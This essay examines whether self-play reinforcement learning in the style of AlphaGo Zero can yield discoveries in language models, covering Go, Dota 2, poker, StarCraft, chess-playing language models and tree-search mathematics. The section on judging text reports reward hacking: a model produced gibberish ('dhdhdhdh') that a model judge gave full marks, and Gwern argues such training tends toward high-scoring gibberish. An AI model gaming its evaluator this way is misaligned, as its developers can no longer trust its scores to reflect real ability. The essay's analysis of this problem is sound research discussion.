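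Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero as a precedent, saying that removing human data raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Removing human data can't account for all of this gain, because Antonoglou recalls that the team also switched to a bigger network with a new design. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it came after the version rated 3,700 but still used human data. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points.

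Silver has revealed little about his methods. He told WIRED that he plans to put agents inside simulations, where they can learn to achieve goals and collaborate, but he was guarded about what the simulations would look like. The company will run its training on Google Cloud with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Three of the six cofounders who joined later had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II.

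*Reward is enough* (2021), an earlier paper by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, gives a reason to think that simulations could produce general abilities. It proposes that different rewards in different environments can lead to forms of intelligence as distinct as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. It adds that even a simple goal may require many skills if the environment is complex. On this view, agents that do better by cooperating might develop a language without anyone training them to use one.

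A superlearner could plausibly discover new mathematics inside a simulation, because a valid proof is valid anywhere. New physics would be harder, because an agent in a simulated world learns the laws that its designers programmed. It would have to go outside the simulation to test any theory about the real world.

### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Sutton doubts that people can build a good enough simulator. He has co-founded a different company, Oak Lab, with another former student, Khurram Javed. They start from the *big world hypothesis*, which *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises as the view that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and so always seems to be changing. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. An agent can't fully model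 a world full of minds as complex as its own, so it has to rely on approximations and keep revising them for whatever part of the world it is in.

This is why Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" and any simulation of the world "microscopic". Antonoglou thinks synthetic data is the answer to the shortage of human text, but he means data that a system generates through trial and error, which Sutton would call experience. Sutton and Javed object to data from programs that people design. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before anyone could generate the right data, but a drone that learned from its own echoes wouldn't need them to.

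The disagreement with Silver is more substantial. Silver's agents would generate their own experience, as Sutton wants, but inside a simulation, which Sutton expects to be too small and partly wrong. Sonya Huang, who co-wrote Sequoia's article on Ineffable, defended simulation to Sutton and Javed by pointing out that some newer self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they differed too much from real driving. He wants agents to learn from "simulators they make themselves", which they could correct from experience without waiting for an engineer.

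Sutton also says that nobody in the field has built a system that learns a model of its environment and then plans with it. MuZero did this in 2019. Javed makes the narrower and more accurate claim that no system does it with abstractions it discovered for itself. MuZero plans one action at a time with its learned model. A person planning a trip thinks in larger steps, such as taking a flight to another city, rather than in individual muscle movements.

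Oak Lab accepts the use of human knowledge. Sutton says there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and Javed is happy for developers to do as much pretraining as they like. Their main complaint is that a language model's weights stop changing once people start using it. If such a model discovers a useful strategy while working, it can keep the strategy only as text, such as notes.

Continuing to train the model on each new example would damage what it already knows, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton and Javed want each weight to have its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change. They would combine this with *continual backprop*, an algorithm that keeps adding new neurons with random weights. Ordinary training gradually reduces the variety that a network starts with, and the new neurons restore it. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model this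 way from the beginning, because the model also needs to learn how to learn. He expects paradigm shifts to come from systems that form new abstractions through their own experience, which he says current models cannot do.

The dispute about simulators mostly doesn't apply to mathematics. Sutton himself lists mathematics with Go as a field where people already know the model. A program called Lean can determine exactly how each step changes the state of a proof, so a system that learns to prove theorems has as accurate a simulator as AlphaZero had.

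## The case that board games are special

Other researchers think Go and chess suited this kind of training unusually well. They accept AlphaZero's results but point out that both games have features that most human work lacks. If the method depends on those features, its success in Go is weak evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

### What Go and chess provide

Five features could matter:

- The rules are exact, and a program can return to any position for free. AlphaGo Zero could try 1,600 continuations before each move because none of them counted. A shop that tries out a new price can't go back to last Tuesday and try a different one.
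- There are few legal moves, about 35 at a time in chess and 250 in Go, according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Spread evenly, 1,600 simulations would try every move in Go about six times. With 100,000 possible tokens, they would miss more than 98%.
- Both players see the whole board, so the value of a position doesn't depend on what either player is hiding.
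- There is one opponent, and in self-play it is always about as strong as the player. A much weaker opponent would teach the program little, and a much stronger one would beat it every time.
- The final score is the whole goal, and a computer can calculate it. Go needed a small change for this. People end a game by agreeing on which stones are dead, and play on if they disagree. In his interview with Dwarkesh, Eric Jang explains that Go programs use stricter rules, which sometimes give a player points for stones that any human would consider lost but leave nothing to judgement.

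Some AI researchers list fewer conditions. Andrej Karpathy wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that an AI can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient (it allows many attempts) and rewardable. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that the method of checking solutions should closely track their quality and ideally rank good solutions against each other. Neither list includes full information or an opponent, so mathematics and programming could qualify as well as Go.

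Wei supports his view by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks and can't show how AI would have done on them.

### The problem of judging text

Karpathy's best-known criticism of reinforcement learning comes from Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He describes learning from the sparse rewards in language-model training as "sucking supervision through a straw". He says training makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the wrong turns, whereas a person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped.

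One remedy is to score each step of a solution, but judging a partial solution is much harder than checking a final answer, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Karpathy says this might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000, because the model being trained learns to produce bad solutions that the judge scores highly. He recalls a run in which a model suddenly seemed perfect at mathematics. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge had never seen in training and gave full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject such text, but the new judge will have other weaknesses.

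Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, made a more general argument before DeepSeek-R1 appeared, asking where the improvement in any self-improving system would come from. The rules of Go determine every possible game, so a program can discover new facts about Go by using more computing power to explore those games. A language model that scores another model's text has no such source of new facts. It can pass on only what it has already learned, and Gwern expects even that to fail, because the model being scored would learn almost nothing except how to produce some peculiar gibberish that earns a high score.

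One reply is that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so a judge could still help a model improve. Gwern accepts that the gains are real, but says they had always run out after two or three rounds. Once the model produces only answers that the judge rates highly, the ratings no longer show which answers are better. Gwern thinks a lasting method would have to bring in facts from outside. For example, a model could work out which open question affects the largest number of its other conclusions, and put that question to a person.

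This is a good argument against relying on model judges, but it is much weaker in mathematics. Gwern says that mathematics and logic, like Go, have much less of an outside world to learn about, and treats theorem proving as a partial exception. DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits this, since it kept improving for thousands of steps using simple rules instead of a model judge.

Karpathy is also less pessimistic than his remark about the straw suggests. In the same interview, he says that RL can discover solutions a person might never come up with. Two months later, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) also quotes, he wrote that models trained on verifiable rewards had developed problem-solving strategies spontaneously. According to Dubach's summary in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said in a later talk that models "fly" on the kinds of task in their RL training and struggle outside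 them.

He does think the years researchers spent on games, including those at OpenAI, were a "misstep". He wanted AI that could do an accountant's job, and didn't see how games would lead to it. His own project at OpenAI was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The project came too early, because an agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward. Developers now build such agents on pretrained models.

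### OpenAI Five and Dota 2

But OpenAI's work on games tested several of the features on the list. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, took about 20,000 actions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

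At each step, OpenAI Five had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. That is closer to the number of tokens a language model chooses from than to the number of moves available to a Go player. The problem was easier than this range suggests, because the network picked one of about eight kinds of action, such as moving or attacking, and chose details such as the target and timing separately.

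OpenAI Five started from random weights and used no tree search. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, and learned through policy-gradient updates, as language models do. Its network was 20 times larger than AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long. Training took ten months, and much of that time went into changing the system as it learned. When Berner and colleagues trained a new version from scratch with the final design, it needed two months and a fifth of the computing power, and won more than 98% of its games against the original.

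On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that opponents abandoned. The games used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five reacted faster than a typical human, in 217 milliseconds on average compared with about 250, and immediately saw information that a player has to click around the map to find.

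It did not learn from human games, apart from using the items that people usually buy to add variety to its training. But it relied heavily on human knowledge. Scripts written by the team decided which items heroes bought and which abilities they improved. The team also wrote a table of rewards based on their own experience of the game. A win was worth 5 to each hero and dying cost 1, while each unit of gold earned 0.006. Destroying a barracks, one of the buildings that protect a base, was worth 6. Every reward *ρ* except the one for winning shrank with the time *T*, in minutes, since the game began:

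$$\rho \leftarrow \rho \times 0.6^{\,T/10}$$

After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth only about 1.3, while a win was still worth 5. Without this adjustment, training would have concentrated on the end of the game, when heroes are powerful and rewards come quickly.

Berner and colleagues also tried rewarding only wins and losses, in a smaller experiment. They used a rating scale on which random play scores 0, a simple scripted program that can beat beginners scores about 100, and the version that beat OG scores 254. The system rewarded only for wins and losses reached 155. It could therefore learn to play fairly well without the hand-written rewards, though much more slowly. It remains unknown whether it could have learned to beat the champions this way.

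The evidence that OpenAI Five found new strategies is weaker than the evidence that it played well. Berner and colleagues say that its final style was similar to human play in many broad respects. It moved heroes between areas of the map more often than people do, attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking, and was quicker to use resources that people save for later. None of these habits is as clear an example of a new strategy as AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequence. They probably helped, but nobody tested them separately, and the hand-written rewards may have encouraged some of them.

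### Pluribus and six-player poker

Poker lacks two of the features of board games, because players hide their cards and often face more than one opponent. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker.

Hidden information causes trouble for ordinary search. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly and the second then responds. Suppose the first player's search assumes that the opponent will choose each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so always playing rock scores as well as any other strategy. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper. The value of a choice therefore depends on how often the player makes it, which isn't true in Go.

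Pluribus used a modified search in which each simulated player could choose among four strategies for play beyond the next few moves, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. These were the strategy Pluribus had learned in training and versions of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. Giving the simulated players these options made it harder for Pluribus to settle on a plan that worked against only one kind of reply.

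The strategy it learned in training came from self-play, starting with random play and using no human games. After each simulated hand, Pluribus went back through one player's decisions and worked out what the alternatives would have earned. It kept a running total of the difference for each action *a*, called its *regret*:

$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(v_t(a) - v_t\big)$$

Here *v<sub>t</sub>(a)* is what the player would have earned by taking action *a* in round *t* of training, and *v<sub>t</sub>* is what the player earned on average with the current strategy. If a player always folded a certain hand, earning zero, and calling would have won $200, the regret for calling rose by 200. Pluribus then called more often with that hand. Early rounds counted for less because their play was almost random. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 on rented computers.

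A six-player game also lacks a guarantee that exists in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In those two-player games, there is always a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns at any advantage built into the rules. This strategy is part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own. With more players, playing an equilibrium strategy may not protect a player from losing. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a place on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and sellers who choose their places from different equilibria may end up close together.

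Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without the guarantee. Against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand). Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* calls this a very high rate. Pluribus also won when five copies of it played against one professional. According to Facebook AI (2019), its opponents included two winners of the World Series of Poker Main Event.

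Pluribus's designers simplified the game, though. A player can bet any whole number of dollars from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considered at most 14 sizes at a time. Poker also gives players little reason to form alliances, unlike the board game Diplomacy. As for new strategies, Carnegie Mellon University reported some surprising features in Pluribus's play, and Brown, one of its creators, thought that professionals might change their own play as a result. His opinion has some value, but it is a prediction about his own program.

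### Which features the games have tested

| | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | MuZero, on board games | OpenAI Five | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator for training | Yes | Yes, but its search used a learned model | Yes | Yes |
| Short list of moves | Yes | Yes | No | Only after designers cut it |
| Full information | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Opponents in training | One equal | One equal | One team, usually equal | Five copies of itself |
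| Reward | Final result | Final result | Final result plus hand-written rewards | Money won |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, modified |
| Passed the best people | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a restricted game | Yes |

Self-play can work without full information, as it did for both OpenAI Five and Pluribus. It can also work without a short list of moves or tree search, at least when the actions are as structured as Dota 2's and the training is long enough. Poker shows that it can work with more than two players. However, neither system lacked all of these features at once, since OpenAI Five played a game with only two sides, and Pluribus used search and a short list of bets.

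The importance of a strong opponent is harder to assess. MuZero set records on Atari games, where the program plays for points and has no opponent that improves with it. But all the systems in the table learned their competitive games by playing against themselves.

Each of the systems trained with an exact simulator. Even MuZero learned its model from games that followed the rules perfectly. Berner and colleagues limit their own conclusion in a similar way, expecting their methods to work in any game between two opposing teams, provided developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies in parallel.

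All of these game-playing systems also relied on a final result that a program could calculate. OpenAI could count wins to check whether its hand-written rewards for Dota 2 were well chosen. A developer who trains a model to write business plans has no such count to check the reward against. Mathematics with a proof checker has both an exact simulator and a definite result, so the games give little reason to think that self-play will fail there. Programming is less certain, because code can pass every test and still be wrong.

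## Whether starting from human data limits or enables discovery

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, while today's language models all begin with human text. Whether that text is a handicap depends on three separate claims:

- Imitation limits how strong a system can become.
- A human starting point steers exploration towards human methods, even after reinforcement learning (RL).
- A human starting point makes the first success possible, because without it the system would never earn a reward to learn from.

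These claims are compatible. Human data could get a system started and also narrow what it goes on to find.

### Imitation and final strength

Silver and colleagues trained a network to copy human Go players, using the same 20-block design as AlphaGo Zero and the same training time of three days. The imitator picked the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero beat it. The imitator had learned from amateur games on an online server, so training on stronger players' games might have made it stronger. AlphaGo Zero also had the lower error in predicting who won professional games, 0.177 against 0.207 in their table, although Silver and colleagues write that the imitator was better at this.

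The imitator never went on to play against itself, so the result shows that self-play beats imitation alone, but not that starting with imitation does any harm. AlphaGo Master is a closer test. It started by imitating human games, then trained with the same RL algorithm, network architecture and search method as AlphaGo Zero. It was rated 4,858, against AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, and lost their match by 11 games to 89, about what the ratings predict.

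Besides starting from human games, Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in using input features that people had designed and in judging positions partly by playing quick simulated games to the end. The version of AlphaGo Zero that beat it had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days, but Silver and colleagues don't report the size of Master's network or how long it trained. We therefore can't tell how much of the 327-point gap, if any, came from starting with human games.

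The 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol is even weaker evidence. Silver and colleagues compared the old and new network designs by training both on the same self-play games. A newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead would win about 999 games in 1,000, so network design could account for most of the result.

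Master learned first from human games and then through RL, and it beat top professionals 60–0. A system trained this way can therefore go far beyond human strength.

Human data limits even pure imitation less than it seems to. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, cites evidence that models trained only to predict recorded games can reach a higher Elo rating than any player in those games. This is probably because players make different mistakes, so the most popular move in a position is often better than the one any single player would choose. But a system can outplay people this way without discovering anything, since picking the most popular human move gives it no obvious way to find moves that people don't play.

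### AlphaStar without human games

The strongest evidence that a system may need human data comes from StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that a player has about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of current and past versions of itself, some of which specialised in finding the others' weaknesses. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and the finished system was above 99.8%.

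In a smaller experiment, with one map and one match-up, Vinyals and colleagues varied how much human data AlphaStar used:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation with no RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, plus a reward for following strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

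On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. The version without human data would lose more than 80% of its games against the very easy opponent.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose AlphaStar has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and flies them badly, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building aircraft. To find out that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and use them well by accident, over thousands of steps, whereas human games contain the whole sequence.

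After AlphaStar learned to imitate human games, reinforcement learning alone added only 84 Elo points, while a penalty for departing from the imitation policy added another 380. Human data therefore gave AlphaStar a good start and also kept it trying a variety of human strategies that it might otherwise have abandoned. This complicates the idea that human data narrows exploration, since in StarCraft the human games supplied much of the variety.

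"Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" calls finding new strategies through simple self-play "intractable" in StarCraft. David Silver, who now wants to build a superlearner that learns without human data, was one of the paper's two corresponding authors. His view may have changed, or he may think that better exploration methods can solve the problem.

The experiment doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch. Each run stopped after 10 billion steps, and a longer one might have got further. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game of similar complexity, without imitating human games, although people still guided its early learning through hand-written rewards.

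### Language models that learn chess and Go

Chess is a good test of how much knowledge a language model needs before RL, because a chess program can grade every move and ordinary pretraining includes little chess. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. A separate chess network rewarded each move according to the chance of winning after it. The models improved, then levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, while a program rated 1800, about the level of a good club player, solves 66.5%. When only the correct move earned a reward, two of the three models failed completely.

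To find the cause, Hwang and colleagues gave the original models a position and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. None of the models gave a correct answer. Training on 1,000 examples of reasoning from o3, a stronger OpenAI model, made their explanations more thorough but did not raise the plateau. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models knew too little chess for RL to build on. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports the same plateau in another chess model, although RL reduced its illegal moves and stopped it from claiming checkmates that weren't there.

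A plateau in small models could have other causes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the role of prior knowledge more directly by controlling how much the models had. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games, and stopped this training at different points. The models then practiced writing out possible lines of play before RL on puzzles, where they received a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

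Models that predicted human games better before RL solved more puzzles after it. When RL used the most computing power, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.99, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models that had seen more human games also tended to improve faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. This supports Hwang and colleagues' explanation, at least for models of this size.

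A language model with enough prior knowledge can get much further. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model, LoGos, to play Go. They started with about 10 million positions that the Go program KataGo had analysed, along with general examples of reasoning in mathematics and code. RL then rewarded LoGos for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly. On a test of 1,000 positions, LoGos's score rose from 60–70% to 88.6%. A version of KataGo that imitates top human players scored 87.8%.

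When Ma and colleagues applied RL to ordinary language models without first training them on the Go examples, the models never reached 67.4%, the score of a KataGo version that imitates beginners. General reasoning training did not make up for the missing Go knowledge, and models that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's answers did worse than models that hadn't.

Choosing good moves in a sample of positions is easier than playing whole games well. *TsuGO* (2026), a paper on Go problems about whether a group of stones lives or dies, describes testing LoGos on one such problem. LoGos gave a wrong answer and discussed the position as if it were an ordinary game. One failure is weak evidence, but these problems depend on exact calculation, which a general sense of good moves can't replace.

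In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no known language model played competition-level chess by reasoning in words. In October, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen described QUEEN, which reached a rating of 2697, in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale, and the best general-purpose model they tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 2201.

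QUEEN can read the internal activity of a chess engine's neural network, so it has far more chess knowledge than an ordinary language model. Its starting version was rated 1782, compared with 514 when Bhaskar and colleagues left out the engine's network. QUEEN then improved over seven rounds of training. In each round, it analysed the positions after its most promising moves, another language model combined the analyses, and QUEEN trained on the results that the chess program Stockfish did not judge to be worse. QUEEN therefore learned by imitating improved answers rather than through RL.

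None of these experiments could have shown a language model discovering better chess or Go moves than those of the programs that graded it. LoGos earned the full reward only for KataGo's first choice, so a better move would have scored less. Shen and colleagues rewarded only the known solution to each puzzle. Hwang and colleagues' grader had learned from Stockfish, and Stockfish also filtered QUEEN's training data. A fairer test of discovery would reward a language model for winning games, as AlphaZero's training did.

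High scores on chess puzzles may not reflect much reasoning. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model only on positions paired with their best moves. It outscored two chess language models more than 100 times its size, each on a different set of puzzles. Tang concludes that such models' scores come largely from pattern-matching.

### Why language models do not start from random weights

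Shen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that RL for language models always starts from a pretrained model, and that learning from experience alone is "not yet practical". A model with random weights would almost never earn a reward.

Easier tasks could produce some early rewards. A developer might start with questions that have one-token answers, then slowly move to questions with longer answers. This could work in a small formal language, such as one for writing proofs, where the rules define everything the system needs to know.

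Training from scratch with only a reward for correct answers would be a poor way to learn English, because the reward doesn't depend on using words the way people do. A system that worked out the answers in its own notation would be rewarded just as highly. The system would also have to learn by guessing that Paris is the capital of France. In pretraining, by contrast, the model reads such facts and gets a correction at every token.

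Human text defines much of what a language model has to learn if people are to talk to it, besides helping the model earn its first reward. Silver's superlearner would also need a source of human language, unless its simulated world somehow led it to the same words.

### How a human start affects exploration

Starting from human examples doesn't rule out unusual ideas. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its search chose Move 37 even though it had learned that people would rarely play it.

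AlphaGo Zero's training also had a simple way to avoid getting stuck in habits. At the start of each search, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the policy:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the probability that the network gives to move *a*, and *η<sub>a</sub>* is that move's share of the noise. Most of the noise lands on a few random moves, so the search will occasionally explore in depth a move to which the network gave almost no probability. If the move is bad, the search drops it.

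Exploring through random play works in Go because a random legal move still leads to a normal position, whereas a random token in the middle of a proof usually spoils the proof. Language models can try different answers by sampling from their policy, but that policy came from human text, so starting from human data is more likely to limit exploration in language than in Go.

A system can develop what looks like a human habit without training on human data. People and self-taught systems often choose the same move because it is good. AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network, trained without human games, chose the professional's move in 51.3% of positions, slightly more often than the weaker 20-block version.

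In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI tested how human examples affect reasoning. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without example answers, partly because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit exploration. The model reached 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI therefore started training DeepSeek-R1 with thousands of readable examples. That model scored 59.0% on the same competition after those examples, 74.0% after a round of reinforcement learning and 79.8% after the remaining stages.

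The examples apparently did no lasting harm, but they didn't help much with mathematics either. DeepSeek-R1 also went through several extra stages of training, so comparing it with DeepSeek-R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Both models started from the same pretrained model, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero did depend on human data, unlike AlphaGo Zero, despite the "Zero" in its name.

Later work suggests that example answers matter most when they add knowledge that pretraining left out. LoGos couldn't get past beginner level in Go without them, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pretraining already included plenty of mathematics. The examples don't have to sound human. QUEEN's first examples were explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose language model. Bhaskar and colleagues tried replacing them with fixed templates filled in using Stockfish's hand-written rules for judging positions.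 The template version started at 2115, compared with 1782 for the original, and was still ahead three rounds later, at 2497 to 2346.

But too much imitation can hold a model back. Ma and colleagues compared one pass through the Go examples with two. The model given two passes was better at the start of RL but ended up worse. They don't explain why, but a model that has copied its examples more closely probably tries fewer alternatives. KataGo chose the moves in those examples, so the problem may come from imitation in general rather than human data in particular.

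Shen and colleagues tracked how RL changed a model's preferences for individual chess moves. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model had preferred from the start. Wrong moves earned no reward, so this effect presumably carried over from other puzzles where a similar move was right.

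Both effects became more common as the puzzles got harder, and harder puzzles are where a new idea would be most useful. RL can therefore find good moves that starting from human data makes unlikely, but it can also reinforce the model's existing mistakes. It is still unclear whether finding such moves gives a model new abilities or only brings out ones it already had. In the two models whose reasoning Shen and colleagues examined most closely, RL increased the number of candidate moves but barely deepened the search, and the models still struggled with lines of play longer than five moves.

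## What tree search supplies, and whether language models have a substitute

The chess models that Shen and colleagues trained had to learn to look ahead, whereas AlphaGo Zero was given a procedure for it, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It used MCTS both to choose moves and to produce training targets. Standard language model training has no such procedure, so whether language models can make discoveries like AlphaGo Zero's depends partly on whether something else can take the place of MCTS.

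### How the search works

The tree starts with only the position on the board. Each simulation then has four steps:

1. Select: the search follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated yet.
2. Expand: it adds branches for the legal moves in that position.
3. Evaluate: the network takes the position and returns a probability for each move and a value for the position.
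4. Back up: the search goes back along its path, adding one visit to each move and updating the move's average value. The value changes sign at each step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Silver and colleagues define the most promising move as the one with the highest score on this formula:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q*, *P* and *N* are the move's average value, probability and number of visits, as in the rule that led AlphaGo to move 37. The sum is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second part of the score shrinks when the search tries a move and grows slowly while it tries others, so the search eventually tries even a move to which the network gives a low probability.

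Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. C is the best move, perhaps because it prepares a capture a few moves later. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Every simulation through A returns 0.1, through B −0.1 and through C 0.5, though in a real search the values would vary. Untried moves have a value of 0, *c* is 1, and the first simulation goes through A, the move with the highest probability.

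After ten simulations, A has eight visits, B has two and C has none. The scores are now

$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad 0.1 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{10}/9 \approx 0.311\\
B:&\quad {-0.1} + 0.3 \times \sqrt{10}/3 \approx 0.216\\
C:&\quad 0 + 0.1 \times \sqrt{10}/1 \approx 0.316
\end{aligned}$$

C has a slightly higher score than the others, so the eleventh simulation goes to C and returns a value of 0.5. This raises C's score to about 0.67, and the next 28 simulations also go to C.

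| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 3 | 37 |

The network's training target is each move's share of the visits:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}$$

After 50 simulations, this gives 20% for A, 6% for B and 74% for C. The policy part of the training loss, −Σ π(a) log p(a), is 1.88 with the network's original probabilities. It would fall to its minimum of 0.71 if the network matched the target exactly. Once training has moved the network most of the way to the target, the next search from this position will start with C and can use its simulations to explore the moves that follow.

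If the search had stopped after ten simulations, the target would have been 80% for A, 20% for B and nothing for C, so training would have made the best move even less likely, rather than more likely.

### Why training on the search improves the policy

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described the same loop a few months before AlphaGo Zero appeared and called it *expert iteration*. The expert is a slow search, and the apprentice is a fast network that learns to imitate it. The improved network then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger too.

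The researchers tested each part of the loop on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. First they trained a network to imitate a search with 10,000 simulations per move. After several rounds of examples, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search, so a single pass through the network was about as good as the 10,000 simulations. When they then used the network to guide the search, it ran at half the speed but won 97% of its games against the original search. A search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%.

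Anthony and colleagues also trained one network to predict only the move the search chose, and another to predict every move's share of the search's visits. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares distinguish close decisions from clear ones, so training can focus on the positions where a mistake would be serious.

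Starting without human games, the full loop produced a program that beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion. The loop also did better than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, in which the network has to find good moves without a search.

A mathematical result helps explain why visit counts make good targets. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, considered the problem of choosing new move probabilities **y** to maximise

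$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,y_a \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{y}), \qquad \lambda = c\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{m+n}$$

The first part is the average value of the moves under the new probabilities **y**. KL measures how far **y** is from the network's own probabilities **p**, *m* is the number of legal moves, and *n* is the number of simulations so far. The penalty for leaving the network's policy is large at first and shrinks as the search runs more simulations.

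Grill and colleagues proved that AlphaZero's selection rule picks the move where adding visits would increase this quantity fastest. The visit shares therefore follow the best possible **y**. In the example above, the exact solution after 50 simulations is 19% for A, 6% for B and 74% for C, almost the same as the visit shares.

This makes the search a policy-improvement operator, as long as its values are right. Keeping the network's policy would incur no penalty, so the best **y** must have an average value at least as high as that policy's. In the example, the average value rises from 0.08 under the network's probabilities to 0.38 under the visit shares.

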